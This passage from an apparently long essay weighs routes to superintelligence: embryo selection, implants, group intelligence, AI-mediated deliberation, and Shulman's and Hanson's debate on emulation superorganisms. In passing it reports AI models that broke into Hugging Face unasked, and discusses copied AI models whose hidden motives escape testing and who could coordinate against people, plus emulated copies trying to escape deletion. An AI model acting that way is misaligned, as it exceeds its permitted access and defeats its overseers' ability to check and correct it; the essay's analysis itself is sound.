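A long halt in AI development could also give people time to make themselves more intelligent. In his article for The Conversation, Bostrom suggested that the most attractive path to superintelligence might be to enhance people first, through genetic engineering and better institutions. He wanted enhanced people to oversee the arrival of superintelligence, though he didn't expect them to keep up with machines, because computers can ultimately process far more information than any brain. To oversee its arrival, they would have to be adults in relevant jobs beforehand.

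### Choosing between embryos

Embryo selection is the only genetic method that parents can already buy. Doctors create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and a company reads the DNA of each one. The company calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait such as IQ. The parents choose which embryo to implant.

Compared with choosing at random, the expected gain is

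$$\text{gain} = i_n \times \sigma \times a.$$

Here $i_n$ is how far the best of $n$ embryos typically lies above their average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. $\sigma$ is the genetic standard deviation of IQ among siblings, and the accuracy $a$ is the correlation between the embryos' scores and their real genetic differences.

IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. If genes account for half of the variance in IQ, and half of that genetic variance occurs between siblings, then

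$$\sigma = 15 \times \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} = 7.5 \text{ points.}$$

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, used this spread and assumed a perfect predictor, so that $a = 1$. The best of ten embryos would then gain

$$1.539 \times 7.5 \times 1 \approx 11.5 \text{ points.}$$

No real score is nearly that accurate. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) tested one that explained 4.3 per cent of the variance in IQ among 919 young Greek men. That makes $a$ about $\sqrt{0.043/0.5}$, or 0.29, and the formula gives 3.4 points for the best of ten. Simulations of embryos based on real people's DNA gave about 3 points for the best of ten, and 2.5 for the best of five, the number of embryos a typical IVF cycle produces.

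Producing more embryos helps surprisingly little. The best of 1,000 is about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, only roughly double the gain from selecting the best of 10. Some embryos also fail to implant, and older women produce fewer healthy ones.

The result for any one child is very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues considered a future polygenic score that explained 15 per cent of the variance in IQ. The highest-scoring of ten embryos from average parents would have an expected IQ of about 106, but the 95 per cent range would run from 88 to 125, and about one child in four selected this way would still be below average. They also checked height scores in 28 large families with adult children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family's average in five.

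### What newer scores can do

Scores have improved since 2019. One company's researchers report a score that explains about 16 per cent of the variance on a short reasoning test. They also tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings, which matters because parents choosing an embryo are choosing between siblings. Comparing unrelated people can overstate a score's accuracy, because children with high scores often have high-scoring parents who give them a more stimulating home. Siblings share the home, so it can't explain the differences between them.

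The company's score lost only about an eighth of its predictive strength among siblings. By the formula above, this corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.5 and a gain of 5.8 points for the best of ten. The test had only 13 questions, so luck accounts for some of the differences in people's results. If the company has estimated the effect of luck correctly, the gain in underlying ability is about 7.3 points. But the company keeps part of its method secret, so nobody else can check how well the score performs.

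An independent study by Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) found that prediction weakened more within families than it did in the company's data. According to a summary from their university, King's College London (*What do polygenic scores really predict*), the best scores account for up to 18 per cent of the differences between people in cognitive and educational outcomes. If such a score lost half its predictive strength among siblings, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would gain only about 3.5 points.

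These scores can also improve only so far. The independent writer Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, estimated that selecting from ten embryos with a score that used all the common variants could gain at most 9 points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the limit at about 6 points, even with an optimal predictor of the present kind. The table compares these estimates, using the formula to calculate the figure for five embryos where a source gives one only for ten.

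| Score | Gain from best of 5 | Gain from best of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor (Shulman and Bostrom) | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |
| All common variants (Gwern) | about 7 | 9 |
| Company's score, corrected for errors in the test | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| Optimal predictor of the present kind (*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*) | about 4.5 | 6 |
| Company's score, uncorrected | 4.4 | 5.8 |
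| 2019 score (Karavani and colleagues) | 2.5 | 3 |

A gain of three to six points therefore seems realistic with ten embryos, and a smaller gain with five. In *Want a tall, smart child?*, the IVF doctor Polyakov (2026) reports that his group's evaluation also found a likely gain of perhaps a few points. He adds that the scores are based on data from people now in their fifties and sixties, and that the same variants may have different effects in children growing up today.

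Companies are selling the tests anyway. According to Michigan Public's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026), screening costs up to $50,000, plus thousands more for IVF. The companies claim that they have scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents and that dozens or possibly hundreds of babies have been born so far. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review, notes that professional societies consider the method unready and that clinics don't offer it as standard care. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, a 2026 study of breast cancer risk, warns that even disease scores work less well within families and that nobody has fully tested them in embryos.

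Selection may also have side effects. Karavani and colleagues point out that variants linked to higher IQ are also linked to autism and anorexia. The company found no link between its own score and autistic symptoms in nearly 6,000 children, but this doesn't rule out other harms.

### Why it would come too late

A child born from an embryo selected in late 2026 will turn 25 in 2052. Most researchers need at least that long to become useful, so embryo selection can't affect research for 20 to 30 years. Nearly all the forecasts in the RAND study put AGI before then. There could even be a human emulation by 2052, if Schons's optimistic date is right.

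The numbers are also far too small. If 1,000 selected children were born each year and each gained five IQ points, the number with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 1.4 to about 3.8. That adds two or three exceptionally able people a year worldwide. Adding 2,500 a year would take a million selected children a year, and most of those 2,500 would not become AI researchers.

### Repeated selection and gene editing

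Selecting embryos repeatedly could achieve far more than selecting once. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn stem cells from them into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat the process. Several generations of selection could then take place in a few years, with no children born until the end. *Iterated embryo selection* credits the idea to Carl Shulman in 2009 and suggests that it could raise a trait by several standard deviations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation where Shulman had been a research fellow, drew attention to the method in its *New Paper* (2013) because gains that large could matter for AI strategy.

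Five rounds at 5.8 points each would add at most 29 points, and five rounds with a perfect predictor would add at most 58. The real gains would be smaller, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation and the scores would be applied to combinations of genes that nobody has ever had. A score that predicts differences between ordinary siblings might fail badly so far outside the normal range.

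Nobody can yet make usable human eggs or sperm from stem cells. *Iterated embryo selection* cites median forecasts of 2033 and 2036 for the first birth from such eggs or sperm. If five six-month rounds of selection began in 2036, the first children would turn 25 in about 2064. They might be much more capable than children chosen in a single round, but they would start work even later.

Gene editing could change an embryo's variants directly, without a search for an embryo that already has good ones. Gwern's *Embryo editing* used an older study in which the strongest variant was worth about half an IQ point. An embryo has roughly an even chance of carrying the worse version, so an edit made without checking would add about a quarter of a point on average. Several edits could be made in one embryo, and 15 of equal strength would add nearly four points. But most variants have smaller effects,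 and the variant that a study identifies may only be near the one that causes the difference, in which case changing it would achieve nothing. Every edit also risks damaging something else.

### Drugs and implants for adults

Methods that work on adults would avoid the 25-year wait. Bostrom once imagined a cheap, safe drug that improved all-round thinking by 1 per cent. No single scientist would notice much difference, but if all of the world's 10 million scientists took it, the effect would be roughly equivalent to adding

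$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 = 100{,}000 \text{ scientists.}$$

This assumes that a scientist who thinks 1 per cent better produces 1 per cent more science, which is hard to check. No such drug exists. Stimulants such as caffeine help tired people stay alert, but they don't give a rested mathematician ideas she would otherwise have missed. If someone discovered a drug that did, it could spread in a few years, far faster than any genetic method. Gene editing would be harder in adults than in embryos, because an adult's brain has already developed and the edits would have to reach billions of cells.

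Implants that connect the brain to a computer attract more attention. *Biological superintelligence*, a forum proposal, lists Neuralink, Kernel, Openwater and Meta's Reality Labs among the companies that have worked on brain-computer interfaces, not all of them surgical. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubts that healthy people will use implants widely soon, because surgery can cause infection, bleeding or a decline in thinking ability. In one study he cites, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than others on tests of verbal fluency, attention and memory. A patient might accept such a decline in return for control over her movements, but a healthy person would want a very large benefit.

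Bostrom thinks an engineer is unlikely to get a brain implant that speeds up her thinking. The eye can already send the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and much of the brain is devoted to making sense of what arrives. Sending in more data would not make the rest of the brain think faster. To speed up thought, an implant would have to replace most of what the brain does, and anyone who could build that would already have human-level AI, which would not need to be implanted in a brain. The engineer can get most of the benefits of a computer by looking at a screen.

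His argument is weaker for information leaving the brain. People take in information much faster than they can speak or type, so an implant that read a person's intended words might save time. But if a researcher spends a tenth of her day writing, an implant that doubled her writing speed would save her only 5 per cent of the day.

Experimental implants have let paralysed people move a cursor or turn attempted speech into text. The fastest speech implants of 2023 produced 60 to 80 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation. That is remarkable for someone who has lost the ability to speak, but it is still slower than a healthy person, so Bostrom's doubts about enhancement have held up well.

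### Whether a general speed-up helps

Enhanced people would work on many things besides safety. If enhancement sped up every field equally, it would bring everything forward without changing the order. Suppose superintelligence is 20 years away and making it safe would take 25. If everyone works 25 per cent faster, superintelligence arrives in 16 years and the safety work takes 20. The safety work still finishes late, by four years instead of five.

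If enhancement speeds up AI research by a factor $k_A$ and safety research by a factor $k_S$, the safety work finishes first only if

$$\frac{25}{k_S} < \frac{20}{k_A}, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{k_S}{k_A} > 1.25.$$

If AI research went 1.2 times as fast, safety research would have to go more than 1.5 times as fast. A few extra IQ points are very unlikely to make such a difference.

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which grow with time, from step risks, which come from a single transition. He imagines a lever that speeds up large-scale change, such as technological progress, while daily life continues at its usual pace. Pulling it reduces state risks because people spend less time exposed to them. If the risk is 0.1 per cent a year, cutting the exposure from 20 years to 16 reduces the accumulated risk from about 2.0 per cent to 1.6 per cent. But the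 lever does not make superintelligence itself safer, and it leaves people less time to prepare. Treaties and new institutions take years to establish, and cleverer negotiators can shorten that time only to a limited extent. Since Bostrom expects the largest risks to come from superintelligence, his argument gives little reason to want general acceleration for its own sake.

Yudkowsky has made a similar case against faster economic growth. Many teams can work separately on making AI more powerful, but he thinks making it safe requires a few people to solve a long series of problems, each depending on the last. Growth pays for more teams and computers, so it would speed up work on AI's power more than work on its safety. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, expected cognitive enhancement to be harmful for much the same reason. He also pointed out that being smarter is not the same as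 being more rational. A brilliant engineer, for example, can use her ability to find excuses for a project she wants to continue.

The argument about growth applies less neatly to enhancement. Growth mostly adds researchers, who can't easily split up a chain of reasoning that has to happen in order, whereas enhancement would make each researcher better at following the chain. If safety depends on long sequences of difficult thought, enhancement might help it more than it helps AI development, which also needs chips and electricity. Muehlhauser's point about rationality is harder to answer, because the tests that companies use to build their scores don't measure caution.

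Bostrom gives a further reason to expect safety to benefit more. Engineers can often solve a problem by trial and error, and even those of modest ability can get a long way like this if the failures do little harm. Trial and error won't work if the first serious failure is irreversible, as a failure to control superintelligence might be. Researchers would then have to foresee the problem by reasoning alone, which depends much more on raw ability.

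How much this favours enhancement depends on whether people get useful warnings. The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed developers a weakness without causing a permanent disaster. If AI failures remain survivable, much safety work will also proceed by trial and error, and enhancement will help it no more than other research. If AI suddenly becomes uncontrollable, foresight will matter much more. Even then, Bostrom's argument favours large enhancements that arrive in time, and no existing method offers those.

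### Halting AI to enhance people first

Some people therefore want to stop the development of more powerful AI and use the time to enhance people. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares are among the best-known advocates. They think people with their present abilities are unlikely to make superintelligence safe, and that much more capable people might have a better chance.

*Biological superintelligence* proposes a version without an explicit halt. AI more useful than GPT-4 but short of AGI would speed up science, and researchers would use it to produce superhuman minds before anyone built AGI. The paper claims this would entirely avoid the problem of controlling AI. That seems wrong, because the new minds would still have to stop other people from building AGI or find a way to make it safe. Its list of acceptable minds also includes brain-like AI, which might have no human motives.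 A commenter replies that neither emulations nor sufficiently good implants are likely to come before AGI, that altering embryos would probably take too long, and that altering adults would be harder.

The delay is just as serious a problem for a halt to AI. The halt would have to last 20 to 30 years before children selected today could help, and longer if people waited for repeated selection. If it had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have only about a 28 per cent chance of lasting 25 years.

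Even if a halt succeeded, nearly all the benefit might come from the halt itself rather than from enhancement. Suppose it lasts 30 years, and selected children do all the safety research in the last five, working 20 per cent faster than anyone else would have. They would add one year of work to the 30 that ordinary researchers would have done anyway. The case for waiting is much stronger if repeated selection produces people who can solve problems that nobody alive today could solve in any amount of time. Nobody can know in advance whether it will, because no such person has ever existed.

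The 30 years would also carry other dangers, which at a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year would add a risk of about 3 per cent. If superintelligence would otherwise have carried a risk of 30 per cent, the halt would have to bring this below about 28 per cent to make humanity safer overall. That is a modest reduction, and ordinary safety research might achieve it without any enhancement.

Another objection is that screening would be unfair. At $50,000 for screening alone, it would mainly benefit rich families, who already have many advantages. The scores also work less well for people whose ancestors were not European. In one set of American data, the company's score kept about two-thirds of its strength among African Americans, who would therefore gain about 3.8 points instead of 5.8 for the same price. A government could pay for everyone's screening and collect more varied genetic data.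 But a government that encourages parents to select for intelligence would remind many people of the eugenics programmes of the twentieth century, which included forced sterilisation.

*Iterated embryo selection* cites surveys in which only 13 to 28 per cent approved of testing embryos for intelligence, and reports Shulman and Bostrom's reply that approval of IVF was similarly low before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, then rose dramatically. Approval of embryo testing might rise in the same way if the first selected children are healthy and happy. But parents might accept testing to reduce the risk of diabetes and still dislike a programme to produce AI researchers.

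The children could not consent to being selected. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii, 2026) warns of false expectations and of treating children as objects, and suggests that governments consider banning the practice. A girl selected to help control superintelligence might prefer to be a musician. If she turned out to have an ordinary IQ, as some selected children would, her parents might treat her as a failure.

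Embryo selection and editing raise different questions about harm. If the parents had chosen another embryo, this girl wouldn't have existed, so it is hard to say that the choice made her worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Editing changes one particular embryo, and a mistake could leave the child with an illness she would otherwise not have had. Adults who take a drug or accept an implant can decide for themselves, though that choice is less free if their employer expects it.

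### How enhancement and emulation affect each other

Embryo selection would do little for emulation research until the children grew up. A polygenic score can predict IQ without revealing how any of the variants affects the brain, so funding better scores would teach emulation researchers almost nothing about synapses. They might learn more from drug research, because finding a drug that improves learning could require working out how chemicals change the connections between neurons. Researchers would need the same knowledge to write an emulation's update rules, and a company building brain-like AI might need it too.

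Implants have the closest connection to emulation. An implant that stays in place for years could show how the same neurons change as a person learns, which a probe used briefly during surgery or a scan of dead tissue can't do. Medical demand could pay for much of this equipment, even if nobody cared about emulation. But an implant that recorded 1,000 neurons would cover only one in every 86 million. Researchers could use the recordings to help discover general rules, but not to copy a particular person's brain.

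Once an emulation exists, enhancing her would be much quicker than enhancing a biological person. *Biological superintelligence* suggests adding neurons, for example. Researchers could do this in one copy without surgery, leave another copy unchanged for comparison and undo the change if it failed. At five times human speed, they could observe a month of her experience in six days. At $40,000 an hour, running each copy for that long would cost about $5.8 million, over 100 times as much as screening a couple's embryos. But researchers would learn whether the change worked within a week instead of 25 years.

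Emulation would therefore speed up enhancement much more than enhancement would speed up emulation. Researchers would still have to find changes that work, and six days would be too short to notice a gradual change in her character.

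## Collective intelligence in groups of people, emulations and AI systems

People can also solve more problems by organising themselves better, without any change to their brains. For example, if laboratories published their failed experiments, others could avoid repeating them. This would not require waiting 25 years for a child to grow up. In his article for The Conversation, Bostrom hoped that such changes would improve humanity's wisdom as well as its collective intelligence, or ability to solve problems together.

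In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts networks and organisations as a route to greater intelligence partly because they have already made humanity much more capable. Language, writing and printing let people build on each other's work, so a research field can answer questions that none of its members could answer alone. He thinks this route could eventually lead to a weak form of superintelligence, but will more probably help people make progress on the other routes. An organisation is limited by its members' abilities, the cost of passing information between them and its internal politics. Large groups do best on problems they can divide up. For example, ten thousand people can count a country's birds much faster than one person can, but they may be no better at finding the key idea in a proof.

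### Whether groups have a general ability

If some groups are better than others at almost everything, finding out why could help other groups improve. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley and colleagues (2010) looked for such a general ability in groups, using a method that psychologists use on individuals. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor typically explains 30 to 50 per cent of the differences in people's scores.

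The researchers tested 699 people in small groups. In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources, then played checkers against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and one factor explained 43 per cent of the variation in the groups' scores. A group's score on this factor, which the researchers called *c*, correlated at 0.52 with its checkers result. Members' average intelligence correlated at only 0.18 with that result, too weak to distinguish from chance with only 40 groups.

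The second study found a similar factor in 152 groups of two to five people. The groups finished with an architectural design problem, which 63 other people tried alone. The more intelligent people did better alone. Groups with a higher *c* also did better, but their members' average intelligence made no clear difference.

Groups in which a few people did most of the talking had lower scores, with a correlation of -0.41 between *c* and how unequally members took turns. Groups scored higher when their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes. Groups with more women also scored higher, apparently because women did better on the eye test. The turn-taking result suggests that a committee's chair could make it cleverer by getting everyone to speak, but it is only a correlation. People may speak more equally in a capable group because more of them have something useful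 to say.

These numbers make the factor look better established than it is. With five tests, the first factor would explain at least 20 per cent of the differences even if the scores were unrelated. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) reviewed 14 studies and found that Woolley and her co-authors reproduced the factor in every attempt, but independent researchers never fully did. *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (LSE Business Review, 2017) reports one independent team's test of groups that worked together online.

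Across eight samples, Rowe and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on a separate task, so *c* explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in groups' performance on it. The correlation for members' average intelligence was 0.06, but about 80 per cent of the studies were too small to detect such effects reliably. Earlier meta-analyses of group performance, which combined many kinds of study, found a correlation of 0.28 with average intelligence, so having more intelligent members probably does help.

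In *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied to a re-analysis by Credé and Howardson, who had concluded that the data didn't support a general factor of collective intelligence. Riedl, Kim and colleagues, including Woolley, then combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021) and found strong support for one. According to Carnegie Mellon University, how a group worked together was about twice as important as its members' skill.

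This is the best evidence for *c*, but all 22 studies came from the team that proposed it. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) points out that the analysis left out other published studies, most of which had conflicting results. In its own small study of 29 student groups, two factors fitted the data better than one. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) re-analyses the 22 studies and divides the general factor into memory, attention and reasoning.

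The type of task may explain part of the disagreement. *High-performing teams* cites a review that found a single factor on well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles, but not on tasks that involve planning, creativity or conflicting interests. Deciding how to govern AI involves all three, so a high *c* is weak evidence that a group would do it well.

### How AI changes groups of people

AI might help large groups find positions they can agree on. Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system called the Habermas Machine and described their tests of it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Participants write down their opinions on a political question. One language model drafts possible group statements, and a second predicts how strongly each participant would endorse them. The participants then criticise the best draft, and the system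 revises it.

The study's 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The preference was modest, at about 56 per cent according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). A follow-up paper, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), repeats the researchers' view that the AI is valuable mainly because it is fast, fair and easy to use with many people. The AI gave minority opinions their proportional weight in the first drafts and somewhat more after the criticisms.

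An AI mediator can summarise thousands of opinions, but the participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, which would save a lot of time. But a citizen who never reads the other side's arguments can't be persuaded by them, and part of the original machine's success was that people changed their minds.

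*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports the researcher Volpe's objection that Habermas never thought people should deliberate to reach consensus. A system that searches for widely acceptable wording might hide disagreement. For example, nearly everyone could endorse the statement "AI companies should act responsibly", including people who want to halt AI and people who want to speed it up.

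Combining people with AI often works less well than using the better of the two alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, found that people with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two. Results varied greatly between experiments, so some combinations probably work very well.

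*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) suggests why. In an earlier version of the same meta-analysis, combinations of people and AI beat the better partner when people were better than the AI at the task, and did worse when the AI was better. People sometimes overrule an AI that is right and follow one that is wrong, so keeping a person involved doesn't guarantee that anyone will catch the AI's mistakes. In one experiment, radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when a supposed AI gave them incorrect readings of mammograms. As AI improves, it will be the better partner at more tasks, and companies that keep people involved may do worse than competitors that don't.

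AI can also make people's ideas more alike. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who used ChatGPT produced ideas that judges rated as more creative. When other researchers re-analysed the experiment's toy designs, 6 per cent of the ideas from ChatGPT users were unique, compared with 100 per cent of those from people working without it. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) cites similar results for stories and brainstorming.

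This matters because a group's judgement depends on its members making different mistakes. Suppose $n$ advisers estimate the same quantity, each with an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two advisers' errors have correlation $\rho$. The error of their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

Averaging the estimates of 1,000 advisers reduces the variance to a thousandth of one adviser's if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the advisers all consult the same chatbot, the variance never falls below half of one adviser's, and 1,000 advisers are no better than two independent ones.

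Groups can avoid some of this by using AI differently. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), groups that mixed people with AI agents found good solutions faster than groups of only people or only AI, and the people made more unique guesses than they did without AI. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) suggests letting people think of ideas first, in their native languages, and using AI only to refine them. It also cites research showing that groups do better when their subgroups are only partly connected, because an early favourite can't crowd out every alternative. However, each person may gain by asking the chatbot first, even though this harms the group as a whole.

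### Copies that trust one another

Members of a human organisation have different aims and can't easily check each other's motives. Copies of one emulation could avoid much of this problem. This is partly why Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects competition to favour self-sacrificing groups of copies, which he calls superorganisms.

His argument begins with productivity. A company could save the emulated engineer's state when she is rested and thinking at her best. Whenever a short job comes up, it could start a copy from that state and delete the copy when the job is done. Suppose she would otherwise work 8 hours in every 24, at an average of 60 per cent of her best. Her output would be

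$$\frac{8}{24} \times 0.6 = 0.2$$

of what a permanently fresh engineer could produce, so fresh copies would do five times as much work on the same hardware. Shulman expects a gain of several times for tasks that take less than about an hour. The company could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the most successful and delete the rest.

A copy who wanted to go on living would try to escape. The method therefore favours people who don't mind being replaced, and Shulman thinks some people would feel this way. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive if a machine destroyed her body and built an identical one elsewhere. Other people might think deletion is death and accept it anyway, as some soldiers accept death for their country.

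The copies could also trust one another with little checking. They would all start with the same motives, so the company could test one copy thoroughly and rely on the rest. If it replaced each copy before her experiences changed her much, thousands of them could work together with few rules or managers. They could keep a valuable improvement to themselves without patents or courts, because no copy would want to sell it to a rival.

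Where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a small advantage would let a superorganism outbid its competitors. A government could ban superorganisms, but Shulman thinks a country that allowed them might grow so much faster that it could soon dominate the others.

A superorganism might also be more willing to go to war. Shulman imagines a country that can destroy its rival in a surprise attack, but only if it accepts retaliation that kills 90 per cent of its own population. That loss would horrify ordinary people. Members of a superorganism might see it as no worse than routine deletion, because they could run new copies once they had rebuilt the hardware. Threats of retaliation, which now help prevent nuclear war, might not deter them.

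A superorganism that staffed a government and its army with copies could assign a copy to watch each resident. Shulman points out that it could use this power to prevent anyone from building dangerous weapons, to defend a liberal constitution or to create a permanent dictatorship.

Rival superorganisms might also be able to make treaties that human governments can't. Each side would contribute copies to a joint inspection team working inside a program both sides could examine. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, and the program would regularly return them to an earlier state so that they couldn't carry secrets home. Two countries could then check that neither was secretly building a dangerous AI. Shulman concludes that superorganisms would make it easier for one authority to rule the world, which increases the risk of a bad ruler but reduces the risk from uncontrolled competition.

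### Hanson's reply

Hanson disagrees with Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He points out that shared values are common in small groups but much rarer in large ones. The parts of one brain share aims more closely than the members of a family do, and the members of a team more closely than those of a nation. He thinks this is because finding and correcting differences in values takes more resources as a group grows. If so, Shulman's argument shows at most that organisations of emulations will be somewhat larger than human ones.

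Hanson's best objection is that if one copy of the engineer spends a year designing bridges and another spends it designing engines, there may be no way to combine what they've learned in one mind. A superorganism that keeps returning to the same saved copy would lose much of this experience. If it kept both specialists, their values might start to differ. Hanson also suspects that selecting for extreme loyalty would reduce some other quality in emulations, such as mental agility.

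He adds that property rights, contracts and trade already provide most of the benefits Shulman describes. An emulation could agree, before copying herself, that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for hardware. She would need to accept the bargain but wouldn't need to be devoted to a superorganism.

This is a good answer for ordinary business, where courts can enforce contracts. It is less convincing for relations between countries, because no court can force a powerful country to keep its promises. A dictator with an army of copies would also still be a danger, since a superorganism could do a lot of harm without being the most efficient way to run an economy. Hanson accepts that workers copied from one highly trained emulation would coordinate somewhat more easily. Even that could be enough for a coup if the copies ran a country's most important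 computers.

### Groups of AI agents

Shulman's January 2010 talk on the same subject, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, covered intelligent software in general. Much of his argument could therefore apply to designed AI, which companies can already copy.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, describes groups of AI agents as one possible path to superintelligence. It sets a higher standard for superintelligence than Bostrom's, requiring a system to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. By this standard, even a very well organised human institution isn't superintelligent, but a large enough group of AGIs might be.

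A group of AI agents could be organised in several ways. Specialised agents could divide up the work, as a research institute does, or buy and sell services in a market. Alternatively, a central agent could direct many copies of itself. Human organisations need layers of managers because a chief executive can talk to only a few people each day, but an AI chief executive could talk to every employee. The number of agents could also grow quickly. If effective computing power keeps growing roughly tenfold a year for another decade, and future models need no more computing power than today's, companies could then run ten billion copies for every one they can run now.

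Several of Shulman's premises already hold for AI models, but others don't hold yet or remain untested.

| Shulman's premise | Copied AI models in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Owners can make perfect copies | True, including the model's stored memory |
| Owners can use a copy for one job and then delete it | True, and already routine |
| All copies start with the same motives | Probably true, though different instructions can make them behave differently |
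| Owners can find out what those motives are | Not reliably |
| Copies stay loyal to a shared aim | Unknown |
| A group of copies can dominate its rivals | Not so far |

AI also partly avoids Hanson's objection about learning. Genewein and colleagues note that identical AI systems can share the adjustments they make as they learn, so one model can benefit from the experience of many copies. Nobody knows how to do this with brains. But current models mostly stop learning once training ends, so developers have to collect the copies' experience and use it to train the next version.

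Testing one copy helps less than Shulman expected if the tests can't reveal its motives. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did something nobody had asked them to do. Any dangerous tendency that a test misses in one copy will also be in the others, and their ability to trust one another easily could help them act on it together. That trust benefits people only if the copies are loyal to people.

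Identical copies may also be poor at correcting one another. The formula for advisers applies to them too, and their errors are likely to be strongly correlated. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether a group of identical models can become more than the sum of its parts. Today's groups gain mostly from working in parallel and much less from real specialisation. A company could use different models to get a wider range of ideas, but then it couldn't assume that they shared the same motives. A superorganism of emulations would face the same choice, because the similarity that lets copies trust one another also leads them to make the same mistakes.

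### Whether better coordination makes the transitions safer

AI strongly affects collective intelligence, because language models have obvious uses in helping people deliberate and in running teams of agents. Emulation would probably affect it too, since an owner who could copy one good worker would soon want a team. Collective intelligence has weaker effects on AI and emulation. Better institutions would help AI research about as much as they would help any other science. They might help emulation more, because fewer than 500 people work on it directly and those researchers could gain a lot by sharing data and tools, but they would still need money and years of experiments.

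A general speed-up wouldn't by itself make the arrival of superintelligence safer, for the same reasons as with cognitive enhancement. But it matters whether coordination improves inside organisations or between rivals, because an AI company that coordinates its own staff better will probably develop AI faster, while companies that coordinate better with each other could agree to slow down.

Suppose ten companies agree to pause, and the pause fails if any one of them breaks the agreement. If each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its promise, independently of the others, the chance that all ten do so is

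$$0.9^{10} \approx 35\%.$$

If better inspections raise each company's chance to 98 per cent, the chance that the pause holds rises to about 82 per cent, without anyone becoming faster at building AI. Higher intelligence wouldn't necessarily have the same effect, because a brilliant chief executive who can't tell whether her rivals are cheating still has reason to race them.

So far, the evidence that AI speeds up work inside organisations is much stronger than the evidence that it helps rivals restrain themselves. People in the Habermas Machine study lost nothing by agreeing to a statement, while an AI company that paused could lose billions of dollars. Wider use of today's tools will therefore probably speed up AI development more than it improves control. Better inspections and more reliable agreements would be more useful, though they could also help companies collude against the public.

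Shulman's joint inspection teams might be possible before emulations exist, using AI models instead. Two rival governments could each put an AI model they trusted into a sealed computer, let the pair examine both countries' data centres, and allow them to report only whether anyone had broken the treaty. Erasing the models afterwards would protect each side's secrets. But each government would first have to know that its own model was loyal, which nobody can yet reliably check.

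## Whether emulation research should be sped up

Speeding up emulation research could reduce the risk from AI only if emulations arrived in time to help and the research didn't make AI more dangerous first. Bostrom wasn't confident enough to recommend it in 2014, and AI progress since then has made it harder for emulations to arrive in time.

### Positions on funding

Bostrom was unsure whether emulations would make humanity safer overall, given that a second transition, from emulations to AI, would follow. He also worried that an emulation might be good enough to earn money before it was accurate enough to have the original person's values. A company could then start selling its work and lose interest in making it more accurate.

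According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thinks promoting emulation makes more sense for someone who doubts that people can learn to control AI and is less worried about brain-like AI, a second transition and a world of many competing powers. It also makes more sense for someone who expects emulation and AI to become possible at about the same time and wants superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

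The condition about timing matters because money can change which technology arrives first only if the two would otherwise arrive close together. The preference for a middling date presumably matters because someone who wants superintelligence as soon as possible wouldn't wait for emulations, and someone who wants it as late as possible wouldn't want fast emulated researchers working on it.

Doubts about controlling AI are easier to justify now than in 2014, but AI now looks well ahead of emulation. Someone who otherwise agrees with Bostrom should therefore be less keen to promote emulation today, unless AI development stops long enough for emulation to catch up.

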